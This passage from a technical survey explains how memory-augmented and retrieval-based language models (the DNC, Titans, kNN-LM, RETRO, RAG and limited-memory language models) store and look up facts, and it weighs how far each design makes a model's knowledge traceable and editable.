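To store something new without overwriting existing data, the DNC allocates an unused row. Every row has a usage score between 0 and 1, which rises when the head writes to it. After a read, the controller can open a "free gate" that lowers the score. The system then sorts the rows by usage and makes most of the write available to the least-used row. With usage scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 1, the rows receive allocation weights of 0.9, 0.01 and 0. In one test, Graves and colleagues gave a DNC a memory of only ten rows and had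 it copy ten sequences totaling 50 vectors. It learned to free each row after reading it and then reuse it.

The table of links, L, records the order in which the head wrote to rows. Its entry L[i, j] is close to 1 if the head wrote to row i straight after row j. Multiplying a read head's current weights by L moves its focus to the row written next, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it back to the row written before. The controller sets how much each read head relies on moving forwards, moving backwards or searching by content.

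The Neural Turing Machine had content addressing but neither of the other two mechanisms. To read a sequence, it shifted its focus along the row numbers, and a slightly uncertain shift spread the focus over neighbouring rows. It could not free a row, and nothing prevented one block of data from overlapping another. Once its write head jumped elsewhere, the network lost the order of writes before and after the jump.

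### Stories, trains, relatives and blocks

The first experiments used bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about very short artificial stories. For example, if John is in the playground and picks up the football, the system has to say where the football is. A single DNC trained on all 20 types together had an average error of 3.8 per cent and failed two types (an error above 5 per cent counts as failure). The best earlier system trained this way had an average error of 7.5 per cent and failed six. The DNC's results are from the best of 20 training runs, chosen using separate validation questions.

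The researchers next trained DNCs on random graphs (sets of points with labelled links between them), then tested them on real or realistic graphs without further training. The DNC received the London Underground map as 84 triples in random order, such as (Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central). Given a starting station and seven lines to follow, it named every stop on the route correctly 98.8 per cent of the time. It found a shortest route of four steps in 55.3 per cent of cases. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, never got past the first and easiest stage of training on route-following, where it averaged 37 per cent accuracy after almost two million examples.

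In the family-tree test, the DNC was given 54 links between invented relatives and asked questions such as who Freya's maternal great uncle was. It answered 81.8 per cent of the four-link questions correctly. Its training used 400 relation labels, each standing for a fixed chain of links. The input didn't define these chains, so the controller had to learn them in its weights. Editing the memory could therefore change who was recorded as Freya's mother, but not the meaning of "maternal great uncle".

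The last test was a puzzle with up to six numbered blocks on a 3 by 3 board. The DNC read several goals, each with a letter and a list of constraints such as "block 4 left of 1", then had to carry out whichever goal the experimenters named. It learned by reinforcement, from a score instead of correct answers. Across 20 training runs each for the DNC and the LSTM, only the DNC completed the series of lessons.

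The graph experiments also provide good evidence that the DNC's memory and processing are separate. The researchers took a DNC trained with 256 memory rows and changed the number of rows without retraining it. The size of graph it could handle rose and fell with the size of the memory.

### What the researchers could read

The rows of DNC memory hold learned decimals that nobody can read directly. Graves and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression to decode them, on 40,000 pairs of a vector written to memory and the triple the network had just received. They used this decoder to label the rows and follow a complete journey.

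The journey began at Victoria. The network had written each link of the map to its own row, followed by the instructions. One read head then followed the order in which the rows had been written to fetch the instructions in sequence, while the other searched for the stations by content. At the last step, the second head's key decoded as a triple with the destination missing. The row it fetched contained the whole triple, which ended at Tottenham Court Road.

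This is the closest a neural network in this section comes to MYCIN's record of goals and rules. In *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) present it as a way to analyse how the system uses its memory, by visualising which locations lead to which answers. That seems fair for the head movements, which anyone can log, but reading the contents depends on a decoder that can be wrong. The decoder can identify only the kinds of item it was trained to find, and its makers could train it only because they knew what each row should contain. They also left labels irrelevant to the episode out of the published diagram, which makes the memory look tidier than it was.

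In the block puzzle, a second decoder read the memory rows for a goal just after the network had written them, up to about 60 steps before the first move. It predicted that move with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 17 per cent for guesses based on how common each move was. Graves and colleagues conclude that the DNC had made a plan and stored it in memory.

The memory certainly held the information, but the comparison is weak. The starting board and the goal largely determine a good first move, so a decoder might derive the move from a record of those two things. A more convincing test would be to rewrite the row and check whether the network made a different move, but the paper reports no such test. Rewriting a row by hand would also require knowing the network's encoding well enough to write an entry in it.

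The system can also store information outside the memory. The controller in the main experiments was an LSTM, which has its own hidden state. To measure the effect of the link table in a copying task, the researchers switched to a controller without recurrence, so that it could not store the sequence in its own state. This precaution implies that a DNC with the usual controller may fail the test of exclusivity.

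### Later claims of transparency

Several later designs took this separation further. *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers* (Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters, 2021) introduces the Neural Harvard Computer, which separates data from control signals as well as memory from computation. The controller, the memory and a connecting module determine the next operation, while two data modules, either written by hand or trained beforehand, process the actual numbers or pictures. Each head reads or writes exactly one row rather than a blend of several. This rules out ordinary gradient training, so the researchers used an evolutionary method that tries random variations of the weights and moves towards those that score best.

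Every run solved all the training levels on the 11 algorithms tested, which included copying, sorting and searching. In the hardest sorting test, 11 of 15 runs were still perfect on lists that take over a million steps to sort. For comparison, an original DNC trained by gradient descent completed about half the levels on its best tasks and failed early on the rest.

Tanneberg and colleagues state that such strategies "can be interpreted better" than black-box networks. Their evidence is a set of easy-to-follow diagrams of the network's behaviour. In the sorting diagram, the heads pass over the list repeatedly, and each pass outputs the smallest remaining item. In the arithmetic diagram, the network frees and reuses rows as a stack, in which the last item added is the first removed. However, the network follows a recognisable algorithm partly because the researchers trained it with a score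 that counted how many steps applied the correct operation to the correct data.

*Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2020) provides better evidence that separation can simplify a network, though on a much smaller scale and without an external store. Its dual network uses a recurrent layer as memory and a feed-forward layer as processor. The network learned to add two numbers digit by digit, which requires remembering only the carry. A plain recurrent network, where one layer does everything, used ten active units to add in base 10, and only the unit for the carry had a clear meaning. The dual network used two active memory units, both for the carry, whatever the base.

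The researchers could also redraw the dual network as a small diagram of states and transitions. For the plain network in base 10, the diagram was too complicated to print. Noise added during training helped simplify the dual network's diagram by pushing the memory units to either +1 or −1, but the researchers used it in both networks, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. This is one of the few experiments that compare an architecture with and without the separation of memory from computation and then count what is left to explain.

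MAC networks divide each step of reasoning among a control unit, a read unit and a write unit. The original design answered questions about images. Selvakumar, Ramamoorthy and colleagues adapted it to the bAbI stories in *Compositional Attention Networks for Interpretability in Natural Language Question Answering* (2018). They argue that separating control from memory makes the model easier to interpret, because a person can see which words of the question and the story receive the most attention at each step. For example, when asked what Jessica is afraid of, the network first attends to the sentence identifying Jessica as a mouse and then to what mice fear.

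The model answered 92 per cent of questions correctly overall but only 33 per cent of those about finding a path. Selvakumar and colleagues support the case for its transparency with selected attention maps, but do not test whether people understood the model better. In one caption, they acknowledge that the network answered correctly but that its route to the answer was "relatively opaque".

An external memory can also make a network harder to explain. A full explanation has to cover the controller's computation as well as what it wrote to memory, where it wrote it, and when it read it back. The entries are vectors in an encoding the network learned, and several inputs may have contributed to each one.

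La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, uses external memory to make networks easier to interpret. One of the designs, a simplified DNC, keeps a history of its reads and writes, including which part of the input went into which cell. When the network answers, this history is used to rank the parts of the input by importance. If the task is to choose the right ending to a short story, for example, every sentence of the story gets a relevance score. La Rosa tests such rankings by giving the network only the highest-ranked sentence, the lowest-ranked sentence or a random one, and measuring how often its answer stays the same.

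This avoids the problem of unreadable rows because the explanation points to words in the input, so nobody has to decode a vector. It depends on each cell containing mainly what the history indicates, which is less certain when a controller can carry information for several steps before writing it. A second design in the thesis, Memory Wrap, gives an image classifier a memory filled with example images. A person can look at the examples that influenced a decision and see, for instance, that the network relied on misleading ones. This memory is readable because its contents came from outside the network, although the classifier still compares them using learned vectors.

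### Why the DNC did not become standard

The DNC was hard to train. For every task except bAbI, Graves and colleagues found it essential to start with easy examples and raise the difficulty in stages. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) says that the Neural Turing Machine had still been used only on simple algorithmic datasets and that its convergence was slow and unstable. A 2018 review, *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, finds the Neural Turing Machine's results elementary, especially in problem size, compared with those of Pointer Networks, which use attention to select items from their input.

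Much of the difficulty came from writing to memory, which made the DNC more like a computer but less practical. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016) attributes the wider use of Memory Networks on realistic tasks to their inability to modify their memory, which makes them easier to train.

The DNC was also hard to scale. Its experiments needed at most 512 rows, for which the table of links has about 262,000 entries. A memory of a million rows would need a trillion entries. Graves and colleagues had a sparse version that kept about eight links per row with no visible loss, so this problem may have been solvable. Another problem was harder to fix. Each step needs the vectors read at the previous step, so the DNC has to process a text one token at a time, even in training. The transformer, introduced a year later, trains on all the positions in a text at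 once. It kept the content lookup but dropped erasing, allocation and links. Some recent language models use explicit reads and writes again, but they issue the commands as text.

### Titans: a memory made of weights

A newer group of models returns to the idea of a learned memory that changes while the system runs. The best known is Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the start of 2025. Its long-term memory is a small neural network, separate from the attention that handles recent text. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, measures how badly the memory network M predicts the value from the key, and adjusts the memory's weights to reduce the error

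‖M(k) − v‖²

A surprising token produces a large error, which causes a large change to the memory, and a decay term gradually removes old content. As in the DNC, training with gradient descent shapes how the model uses its memory, and the rest of the model's weights stay fixed while the memory fills up. However, this memory does not have rows like the DNC's.

In the simplest case, M is a single matrix. Leaving out the decay and the momentum that Titans also uses, one update of size η is

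M ← M + 2η(v − Mk)kᵀ

The answer to any other key k′ then shifts by 2η(v − Mk)(k · k′), the same kind of interference between overlapping keys as in a ROME edit. A person can log every update to such a memory but can't locate a particular sentence in it, because later sentences have changed the same weights. In the DNC, each link of the Underground map had its own row, although reading the row required a decoder.

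## kNN-LM and RETRO: looking up stored text

The memories in the DNC and Titans are hard to read because the network fills them with learned numbers. Around 2020, researchers began giving language models a store of ordinary text instead, which the model can search but not change. Anyone can read this text, but it may not explain the model's output.

### kNN-LM: an entry for every token

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a store to an already trained language model and called the result kNN-LM, for k-nearest-neighbour language model. They suspected that models are better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting what comes next. For example, a reader who knows none of Dickens's books can still tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" have nearly the same continuations.

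To build the datastore, they ran the trained model once over a collection of text and saved a key-value pair for every position. The key is the 1,024-number hidden state that enters the last feed-forward layer, and the value is the token that came next. Wikitext-103, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, has 103 million training tokens and so produces 103 million pairs.

The system predicts a token in four steps:

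1. The model processes the text so far, x, and produces its usual probabilities, p_LM, along with a hidden state f(x) from the same layer as the keys.
2. A search program finds the 1,024 keys closest to f(x), using the squared distance d between vectors.
3. Each neighbour votes for the token stored with it, and closer neighbours count for more:

p_kNN(y) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))), summed over the neighbours whose stored token is y

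4. The system mixes the two sets of probabilities:

p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

The best weight λ on Wikitext-103 was 0.25. Suppose the text is "Marie Curie was born in", the neighbours give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.8, and the model gives it 0.1. The combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275, nearly three times the model's figure. If none of the neighbours had "Warsaw" as its next token, the probability would fall to 0.075.

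In one example, a passage about a nineteenth-century New Zealand rugby tour ends "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The model gave that word a probability of 0.124, and the neighbours gave it 0.998. Nearly all of that came from a single training sentence about the team's captain. Other neighbours also ended in "impact on the" but were about other subjects and received almost no weight.

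A datastore made from the model's own training text lowered its perplexity on Wikitext-103 from 18.65 to 16.12. Adding a cache of recent text lowered it to 15.79, a record at the time. In another experiment, looking text up worked better than training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens that could search a datastore of 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion.

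### Why looking things up helps

The first experiment's success is surprising because the datastore contained only text that the model had already been trained on. To test whether the datastore helped by preserving details the model had not retained, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second transformer until it could predict every token of the training text perfectly, then mixed its predictions with those of the original. This improved perplexity on the validation text by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore, so perfect recall of the training text was not enough to produce the gain.

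*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) found that much of kNN-LM's gain doesn't require stored examples. The researchers replaced the datastore with a small trained matrix that has one vector per vocabulary token, like a model's ordinary output layer. It differed from that layer only in using the hidden state from before the last feed-forward layer, as the kNN search does, instead of the one after it. Mixing its predictions with the model's lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35. The full datastore lowered it to about 19.1, so a little over half of the gain came from combining predictions based on two hidden states of the same text.

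Xu and colleagues also found that approximate search gave better results than exact search. The usual search program saves time by approximating both the set of neighbours and their distances. When they used the true neighbours and distances, perplexity rose from 19.17 to 19.74. They think the approximation may prevent the system from fitting its training text too closely. The result is hard to explain if the store helps simply by finding the right sentence. But stored examples do contribute something, because perplexity kept falling as the datastore grew, and none of the trained substitutes for the datastore did as well.

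Average perplexity can also improve while most predictions get worse. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that the datastore made the correct token more likely in only 42 per cent of cases and less likely in the rest. Overall perplexity still improved because the gains were much larger than the losses. Three professional editors and teachers compared passages written with and without the datastore, and preferred those written without it 51 per cent of the time.

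Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, repeated the exercise with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, open models with seven or eight billion weights. A datastore built largely from Wikipedia and news lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text for all three, but it didn't help them answer questions from HotpotQA, a test that often requires combining facts from separate passages. One question asked for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and had a guest role in *Twin Peaks*, and the search returned actors from *Stargate SG-1*. Even when the team ensured that the correct answer was always among the neighbours, Llama 3 scored only about 50 out of 100, up from about 25.

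### RETRO: passages inside the network

kNN-LM adds its store at the very end, when the model has finished computing, so the model can't reason about what the search returns. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, brought the text in earlier. Their system, the Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer or RETRO, came from DeepMind, the laboratory behind the DNC.

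RETRO's database holds passages of 64 tokens, each with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. The key for each passage is the average of the vectors that BERT, an older language model, computes for it. BERT's weights stay frozen, so the keys never change and the team could find the neighbours of all the training text in advance. RETRO then works as follows:

1. It divides the text it is processing into chunks of 64 tokens.
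2. At the end of each chunk, it searches for the passages whose keys are closest to the chunk's own BERT vector. In training it retrieves two.
3. A small encoder turns the retrieved passages into vectors, taking the model's hidden states for the chunk into account.
4. While the model predicts the next chunk, every third block from the sixth onwards attends to these vectors. This is cross-attention, which uses the ordinary attention formula but takes its queries from one text and its keys and values from another.

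For example, given the opening lines of *Hamlet*, RETRO retrieved the play and continued it almost word for word. With retrieval switched off, the same model invented a scene in which Francisco keeps repeating "Approach me not".

Working with chunks also saves space. kNN-LM needs 15 terabytes of keys for Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens, while RETRO's index takes 215 gigabytes. This made it possible for RETRO to search 1.75 trillion tokens. The largest RETRO, with 7.5 billion weights, performed about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 on the Pile, a large collection of test texts, with 25 times fewer weights. On Wikitext-103, an ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 22.96, the RETRO team's own version of kNN-LM reached 19.54, and RETRO reached 18.97 using the same Wikipedia text. RETRO reached 3.92 when it searched the entire collection, but this is misleadingly low because the database contained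 some of the test text. Retrieval still helped on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their closest match, so copying accounts for only part of the gain.

### The claim of transparency

The kNN and RETRO researchers both said their models would be easier to understand. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, which applies the kNN method to translation, calls such models interpretable because "the data used to make the prediction can be directly inspected". Borgeaud and colleagues write that with RETRO, people can "directly visualise or modify the neighbours that are being used".

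The claim is partly justified for kNN-LM, because the final probability is a sum. In the Curie example, the neighbours contributed 0.2 of the 0.275, or about 73 per cent, and a person can divide that share among individual entries. But the keys are learned vectors, so the list of neighbours doesn't show why the model represents two contexts as similar. The mixing formula also limits what an edit can do. Suppose someone changes every relevant entry from "Warsaw" to "Vienna", so that the neighbours give "Vienna" a probability of 1. With a weight of 0.25, "Warsaw" is still the more probable answer if the model's own probability for it exceeds that for "Vienna" by more than about 0.33.

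RETRO has no such sum, since the retrieved passages affect hidden states that then go through further layers. The RETRO paper includes samples with colours marking where the output matched a retrieved passage. A match suggests copying, but if the phrase is common, the model could have produced it from its weights. The paper also compares samples with retrieval on and off, which shows that the store as a whole affects the output, but not which passage had the effect.

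There is some evidence that RETRO underuses the text it retrieves. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it answered 45.5 per cent correctly, compared with 30.4 per cent for a similar model without retrieval. A rival system scored 54.7 per cent. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that the rival's design relies more on retrieved passages, and that future work should look for ways to make RETRO do the same.

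In both kNN-LM and RETRO, the network's weights still store facts alongside the database. kNN-LM leaves the original model unchanged, including whatever it memorised. RETRO does about as well as an ordinary transformer when retrieval is off. A finished transformer can also be converted into a RETRO model by freezing its weights and training only the new parts. With retrieval off, the converted model is identical to the original, so it can't have lost any facts. The RETRO paper points out that deleting private text from the database would stop the model from retrieving it. To guarantee that the weights don't contain the text too, the paper suggests differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can retain from any one example.

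Adding retrieval doesn't make the core simpler either. The largest RETRO has about 8 per cent more weights than the transformer it was built on. It is much smaller than the models it matched on the Pile, but its developers did not test whether it was easier to analyse.

### Documents in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is named after a system that Lewis and colleagues published in 2020. They trained their model to use retrieved passages, but in most current systems the model attends to the passages like any other text in its prompt, as *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes.

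| | kNN-LM | RETRO | Typical RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search returns | Next tokens | Short passages and their continuations | Documents or passages |
| When it searches | Every token | Every 64 tokens | Once per prompt, in the basic form |
| Where the result enters | Final probabilities | Cross-attention in some blocks | The prompt |
| Does the core train with the store? | No | Yes | Usually not |

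RAG can therefore work with almost any language model, including one that learned a lot about the subject in training. A newer variant, parametric RAG, converts the retrieved text into small temporary changes to the model's weights. This may help the model combine evidence from several documents, but it is worse for interpretability because a person can read the retrieved text but not the weight changes made from it.

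### When the passage and the weights disagree

The easiest way to find out whether a model's answer came from a passage or from its weights is to give it a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. If the passage says that Curie was born in Vienna, the answer "Vienna" must have come from the passage, and "Warsaw" probably came from the weights.

Early experiments of this kind produced very different results, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with a different name, the model kept its original answer 47 per cent of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluently written false passages, the model followed them 96 per cent of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. The number of passages also matters. Models given 50 to 100 passages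 fell back on a memorised answer less than 3.6 per cent of the time.

Stronger models still have this problem. *Three Regimes* also cites a 2025 experiment in which Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 tasks that called for the model's own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when the context contained a plausible contradiction. GPT-5.2 relied too much on the context, whereas the model in Longpre's experiment had often ignored it. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) likewise describes models as resolving such conflicts inconsistently, and finds that current remedies tend to favour one source or the other.

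It is also difficult to predict whether a model's answer will follow the retrieved passage or what the model learned in training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's popularity is not the best predictor of whether a passage will change a model's answer. Some RAG systems use popularity as a guide, and one might expect passages to have the least effect on answers about well-known facts. The paper measures a passage's influence by how far it shifts the meaning of the model's likely answers, which is more informative than checking whether the passage was in the prompt.

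Using a second model as a checker doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that language models grading answers against a supplied reference can make errors because of their own knowledge.

### Looking for the two sources inside the model

If attention copies from the passage while feed-forward layers supply facts from the weights, researchers could measure each contribution directly. A transformer's attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Some of these, called retrieval heads, copy tokens from earlier text into the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) gives the usual score for a head h:

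score(h) = answer tokens that h copied / all tokens in the answer

A head counts as copying a token if it attends most to that token in the passage when the model writes it. If the answer has four tokens and the head does this for three, its score is 0.75. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) recounts that switching off the high-scoring heads makes models much less accurate about facts in long texts, while switching off other heads does not. The high-scoring heads therefore have a causal role in using the text.

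*ReDeEP* (2024) studies both sources in RAG systems. It compares cases where the model had the right answer with cases where it hallucinated, or made an unsupported claim. In the hallucinations, the copying heads made poorer use of the retrieved text, and certain feed-forward layers added more parametric knowledge to the hidden state. The paper uses this difference to detect hallucinations. To reduce them, it turns the copying heads up and those feed-forward layers down.

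This is better evidence of use than a log of retrieved documents, but it isn't a reliable measure. The copying score misses heads that find a passage by its meaning and help the model paraphrase it, and heads chosen this way don't always carry over to other kinds of text. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues that the relevant heads change as the model writes, so a fixed list will miss some of them. Earlier work had identified "context heads" that favour the passage and "memory heads" that favour the weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a later finding that these can swap roles when the degree of conflict between passage and weights changes slightly, so adjusting one head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

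### Two possible origins for one answer

Experiments with false passages can show whether an answer came from the retrieved text or the model's weights, because the two conflict. In ordinary use they usually agree. If a RAG system retrieves a biography that says Curie was born in Warsaw and the model answers "Warsaw", an auditor can't tell from the answer alone whether it came from the biography.

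The auditor could remove the biography and ask the question again. If the model still outputs "Warsaw", the passage wasn't necessary, but the model may have used it the first time and its weights the second. The auditor could instead replace "Warsaw" with "Vienna" in the biography. If the answer changes to "Vienna", the model can follow the passage on this question, but this doesn't show how much the original passage contributed when it and the weights both supported "Warsaw". Measuring the copying heads would add some evidence, with the limitations above.

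This matters most when someone needs to correct or delete a fact. Even if the model stops answering "Warsaw" once the biography is deleted, its weights may still contain the fact, and the model may produce it in response to a different question. kNN-LM lets us calculate exactly how much probability each entry added, but it has the same problem, because its underlying language model may have learned the same sentence in training. An auditor could trace answers to the store with much more confidence if the core had never learned the facts. This is the aim of training models from the start not to memorise what they can look up.

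## Limited memory language models: facts kept in a database from the start of training

A limited memory language model, or LMLM, learns to look facts up in a database while it learns to write. RETRO also had a store during training, but its training still pushed it to predict every fact in the text, including those missing from the retrieved passages. LMLM training removes most of that pressure for facts in the database. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) proposed the design in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* so that people could control what a model knows. They give the example of a restaurant chain's customer service agent, which shouldn't be able to answer questions about prescription medicine.

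### Writing lookups into the training text

The database stores each fact as a triple, made up of an entity, a relation and a value. In the paper's main example, the original sentence is "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." The training text becomes

Napoleon was born on {Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769} August 15, 1769.

The part in braces is the lookup. The entity and relation form the query, and the date after the arrow is the returned value. The date appears twice because the original sentence stays intact around the lookup. The same triple of entity, relation and date also goes into the database.

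Annotating billions of words by hand would be impractical, so the team automated it:

1. GPT-4o adds lookups to a small set of passages.
2. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trains briefly on those passages and then measures how predictable each lookup is from the text before it. The team discards the least predictable tenth.
3. A second copy of Llama 3.1 8B learns from the lookups that remain and annotates the whole training text.

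The filtering is needed because GPT-4o processes a whole passage at once and can write a lookup that depends on a later sentence. A model that generates text from left to right could never produce that query.

The model then trains on next-token prediction as usual, with one change to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

The mask mₜ is 0 if the token xₜ belongs to a returned value or is the marker that closes a lookup, and 1 otherwise.

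Suppose a model has not learned Napoleon's birthday and gives the date a probability of 0.001. In ordinary training, this adds −log 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss, and the weights change to make the date more likely. In LMLM training, the first copy of the date adds nothing to the loss. The second copy does, but the model only has to repeat the date from the context. If it does so with a probability of 0.99, this adds about 0.01 to the loss, so memorising the date would barely reduce the loss. The model still has to learn when to open a lookup and what to put in the query.

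To look up a fact, the trained model writes an entity and a relation. A separate program converts them into a vector and searches for the triple whose vector is most similar, so a query for (Napoleon, Birthday) can find (Napoleon, Birth Date). The program inserts the triple's value, and the model continues writing. If no triple has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, the program inserts "unknown", which the model has not been trained to handle.

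When Zhao and colleagues required their largest model's queries to match a database entry exactly instead of loosely, its score for accurate biographies fell from 31.9 to 23.5. The database has 8.5 million relation names for 54.6 million triples, or about six triples per name, so many of the names are probably near-synonyms. This could also make editing harder, because a person who corrects one triple may miss another that states the same fact under a different name.

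### What a small model gains

The team trained four models, with 124 to 382 million weights, on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each had an ordinary counterpart trained on the same text without lookups. The database's 54.6 million triples also came from that text, so the counterparts had a chance to learn the same facts.

FactScore measures accuracy in longer passages. A model writes short biographies, a second model breaks them into single claims, and the score is the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, a model completes a factual sentence. The version of PopQA used here contains questions about things whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month.

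| | LMLM, 382 million weights | Ordinary twin | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 31.9 | 14.0 | 34.0 |
| T-REx | 58.1 | 52.0 | 60.5 |
| PopQA | 50.8 | 22.7 | 29.2 |

The twin is the fairest comparison, and the LMLM beat it on all three tests. LLaMA2-7B has about 18 times as many weights as the LMLM, but it answered without a database. Their near tie on FactScore therefore shows that a database can replace many weights in recalling facts, but not that the small model is as capable in other ways.

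On five tests of general language understanding, the LMLM averaged 37.8 and its twin 37.7, while random guessing would score 30.7. The similar scores suggest that moving the facts out did no harm, but neither model had much ability to lose. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models' small size limits the conclusions.

The added lookups also increased training computation by a factor of 1.72 and slightly more than doubled the time needed to generate each token. Annotating the text took more computation than training the ordinary twin, but it only has to be done once.

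A person can read every lookup in the output, which makes an LMLM much easier to trace than RETRO. But the text doesn't always follow the returned value. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-weight model queried the database for the manager who had made him a regular player. The database returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono". The lookup record shows the mismatch, and also that the model can still produce names from its weights.

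Editing facts works better in an LMLM than with ROME and similar methods. MQuAKE-Remastered is a benchmark of questions that depend on several linked facts, some of which have been changed. After further training on questions of this type, the LMLM answered 69.6 per cent in line with the edits, compared with 61.8 per cent for the best rival method, which used a much larger model. Editing weights often fails on two-step questions, but an LMLM can handle them as two lookups. If someone changes Marie Curie's birthplace to Vienna in the database, the model can fetch "Vienna" and then look up its country. Zhao and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound because the benchmark supplied a clean database.

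### How many facts to move out

Moving a fact to the database might not be worthwhile if the model would learn it easily anyway. To find out which facts are hard to learn, Zhao and colleagues trained an LMLM and an ordinary model for one pass through the data and compared their losses on the words after each lookup. A large difference meant that the ordinary model had trouble learning the fact, as with the birth date of Joseph Avellone, a doctor and politician. The lookup for the prefecture that contains "Kagoshima District, Kagoshima" made almost no difference, since the answer is in the name.

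They then trained models with 176 million weights that moved out different shares of the facts, starting with the hardest.

| Share of facts moved out | FactScore |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.1 |
| 25% | 17.2 |
| 50% | 26.1 |
| 75% | 27.1 |
| 90% | 29.2 |
| 100% | 30.6 |

Moving more facts into the database always helped, but the first half accounted for 78 per cent of the improvement. A developer who cared only about accuracy could reasonably stop there. For someone who wants only the database to hold the facts, the remaining, easier half matters most, because a model will learn those facts from its training text unless something prevents it. Some of them can't be removed at all. For example, any model that understands place names can work out where Kagoshima District is.

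The experiment also covers only facts that fit into triples. Zhao and colleagues have not found a good format for other kinds of knowledge, such as scientific explanations.

### Co-LMLM: a hidden state as the query

In July 2026 an overlapping team at Cornell University published *Co-LMLM*, which drops the triples. A fact can now be any short stretch of a document, such as a name, a date or a phrase like "25 medals in total". One small model marks these stretches in the training text. Because it only marks words already there, it can't invent a fact. For each stretch, a second small model writes a question that the stretch answers.

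The larger change is that a hidden-state vector replaces the written query. The model produces a single marker that means "a fact goes here", and the system compares the model's hidden state at that position with the keys in the index. It inserts the text of the best match, and the model continues generating. As before, the training loss excludes the inserted text.

For this to work, hidden states that call for the same fact have to be similar. The training adds a second loss that compares the hidden state f at a marker with a vector q for the matching question, computed by the same model. For each fact, it tries to increase

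exp(f · q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f · qₖ/τ)

where the sum covers all the questions in the current batch. A second term does the same in the other direction, from question to fact. The constant τ is 0.07, which makes small differences count for a lot. If the right question has a dot product of 0.9 with f and a wrong one has 0.7, the right one gets about 17 times as much weight.

After training, the team runs the model over the documents again and saves an entry for every marker. Each entry has the hidden state as its key and the exact wording as its value, and it points to its source document. Wikipedia yields about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million triples from an improved version of the original LMLM pipeline. Adding FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, brings the total to 2.2 billion.

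The main model has 360 million weights and was trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, followed by a final stage that mixed in Wikipedia. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult questions with short answers, it answered 21.7 per cent correctly, compared with 1.3 per cent for its ordinary counterpart. The paper notes that this is in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a public leaderboard. The comparison favours the small model, because the benchmark is meant to measure what models can answer from their weights and Co-LMLM searched the Wikipedia index.

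Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation is a better comparison. Given four Wikipedia passages with each question, the twin reached 15.3 per cent on SimpleQA and beat Co-LMLM by 42.5 to 36.9 on TriviaQA, a broad quiz, and by 86.4 to 54.5 on T-REx. Co-LMLM is therefore not consistently more accurate than ordinary retrieval, and its advantage for interpretability depends on whether its weights hold fewer facts.

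The team also examined 100 of the model's answers to PopQA questions. Of the 45 wrong answers, 32 came from fetching the wrong text and 12 from not looking up the relevant fact. In the remaining case, the model fetched the right answer but didn't give it. Some questions were ambiguous. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model fetched Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. In each of these cases, a person could see which text the model had fetched, which is rarely possible when an ordinary model gets a fact wrong.

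Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 of the 1,399 PopQA answers but spoiled 63 that had been right.

### Forgetting an author who never existed

A separate database should make it easy to remove information, for example when someone asks a company to delete their personal data. Maini and colleagues (2024) built TOFU to test this kind of unlearning. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A model trains on all of them and then has to forget some, in this case ten authors (5 per cent).

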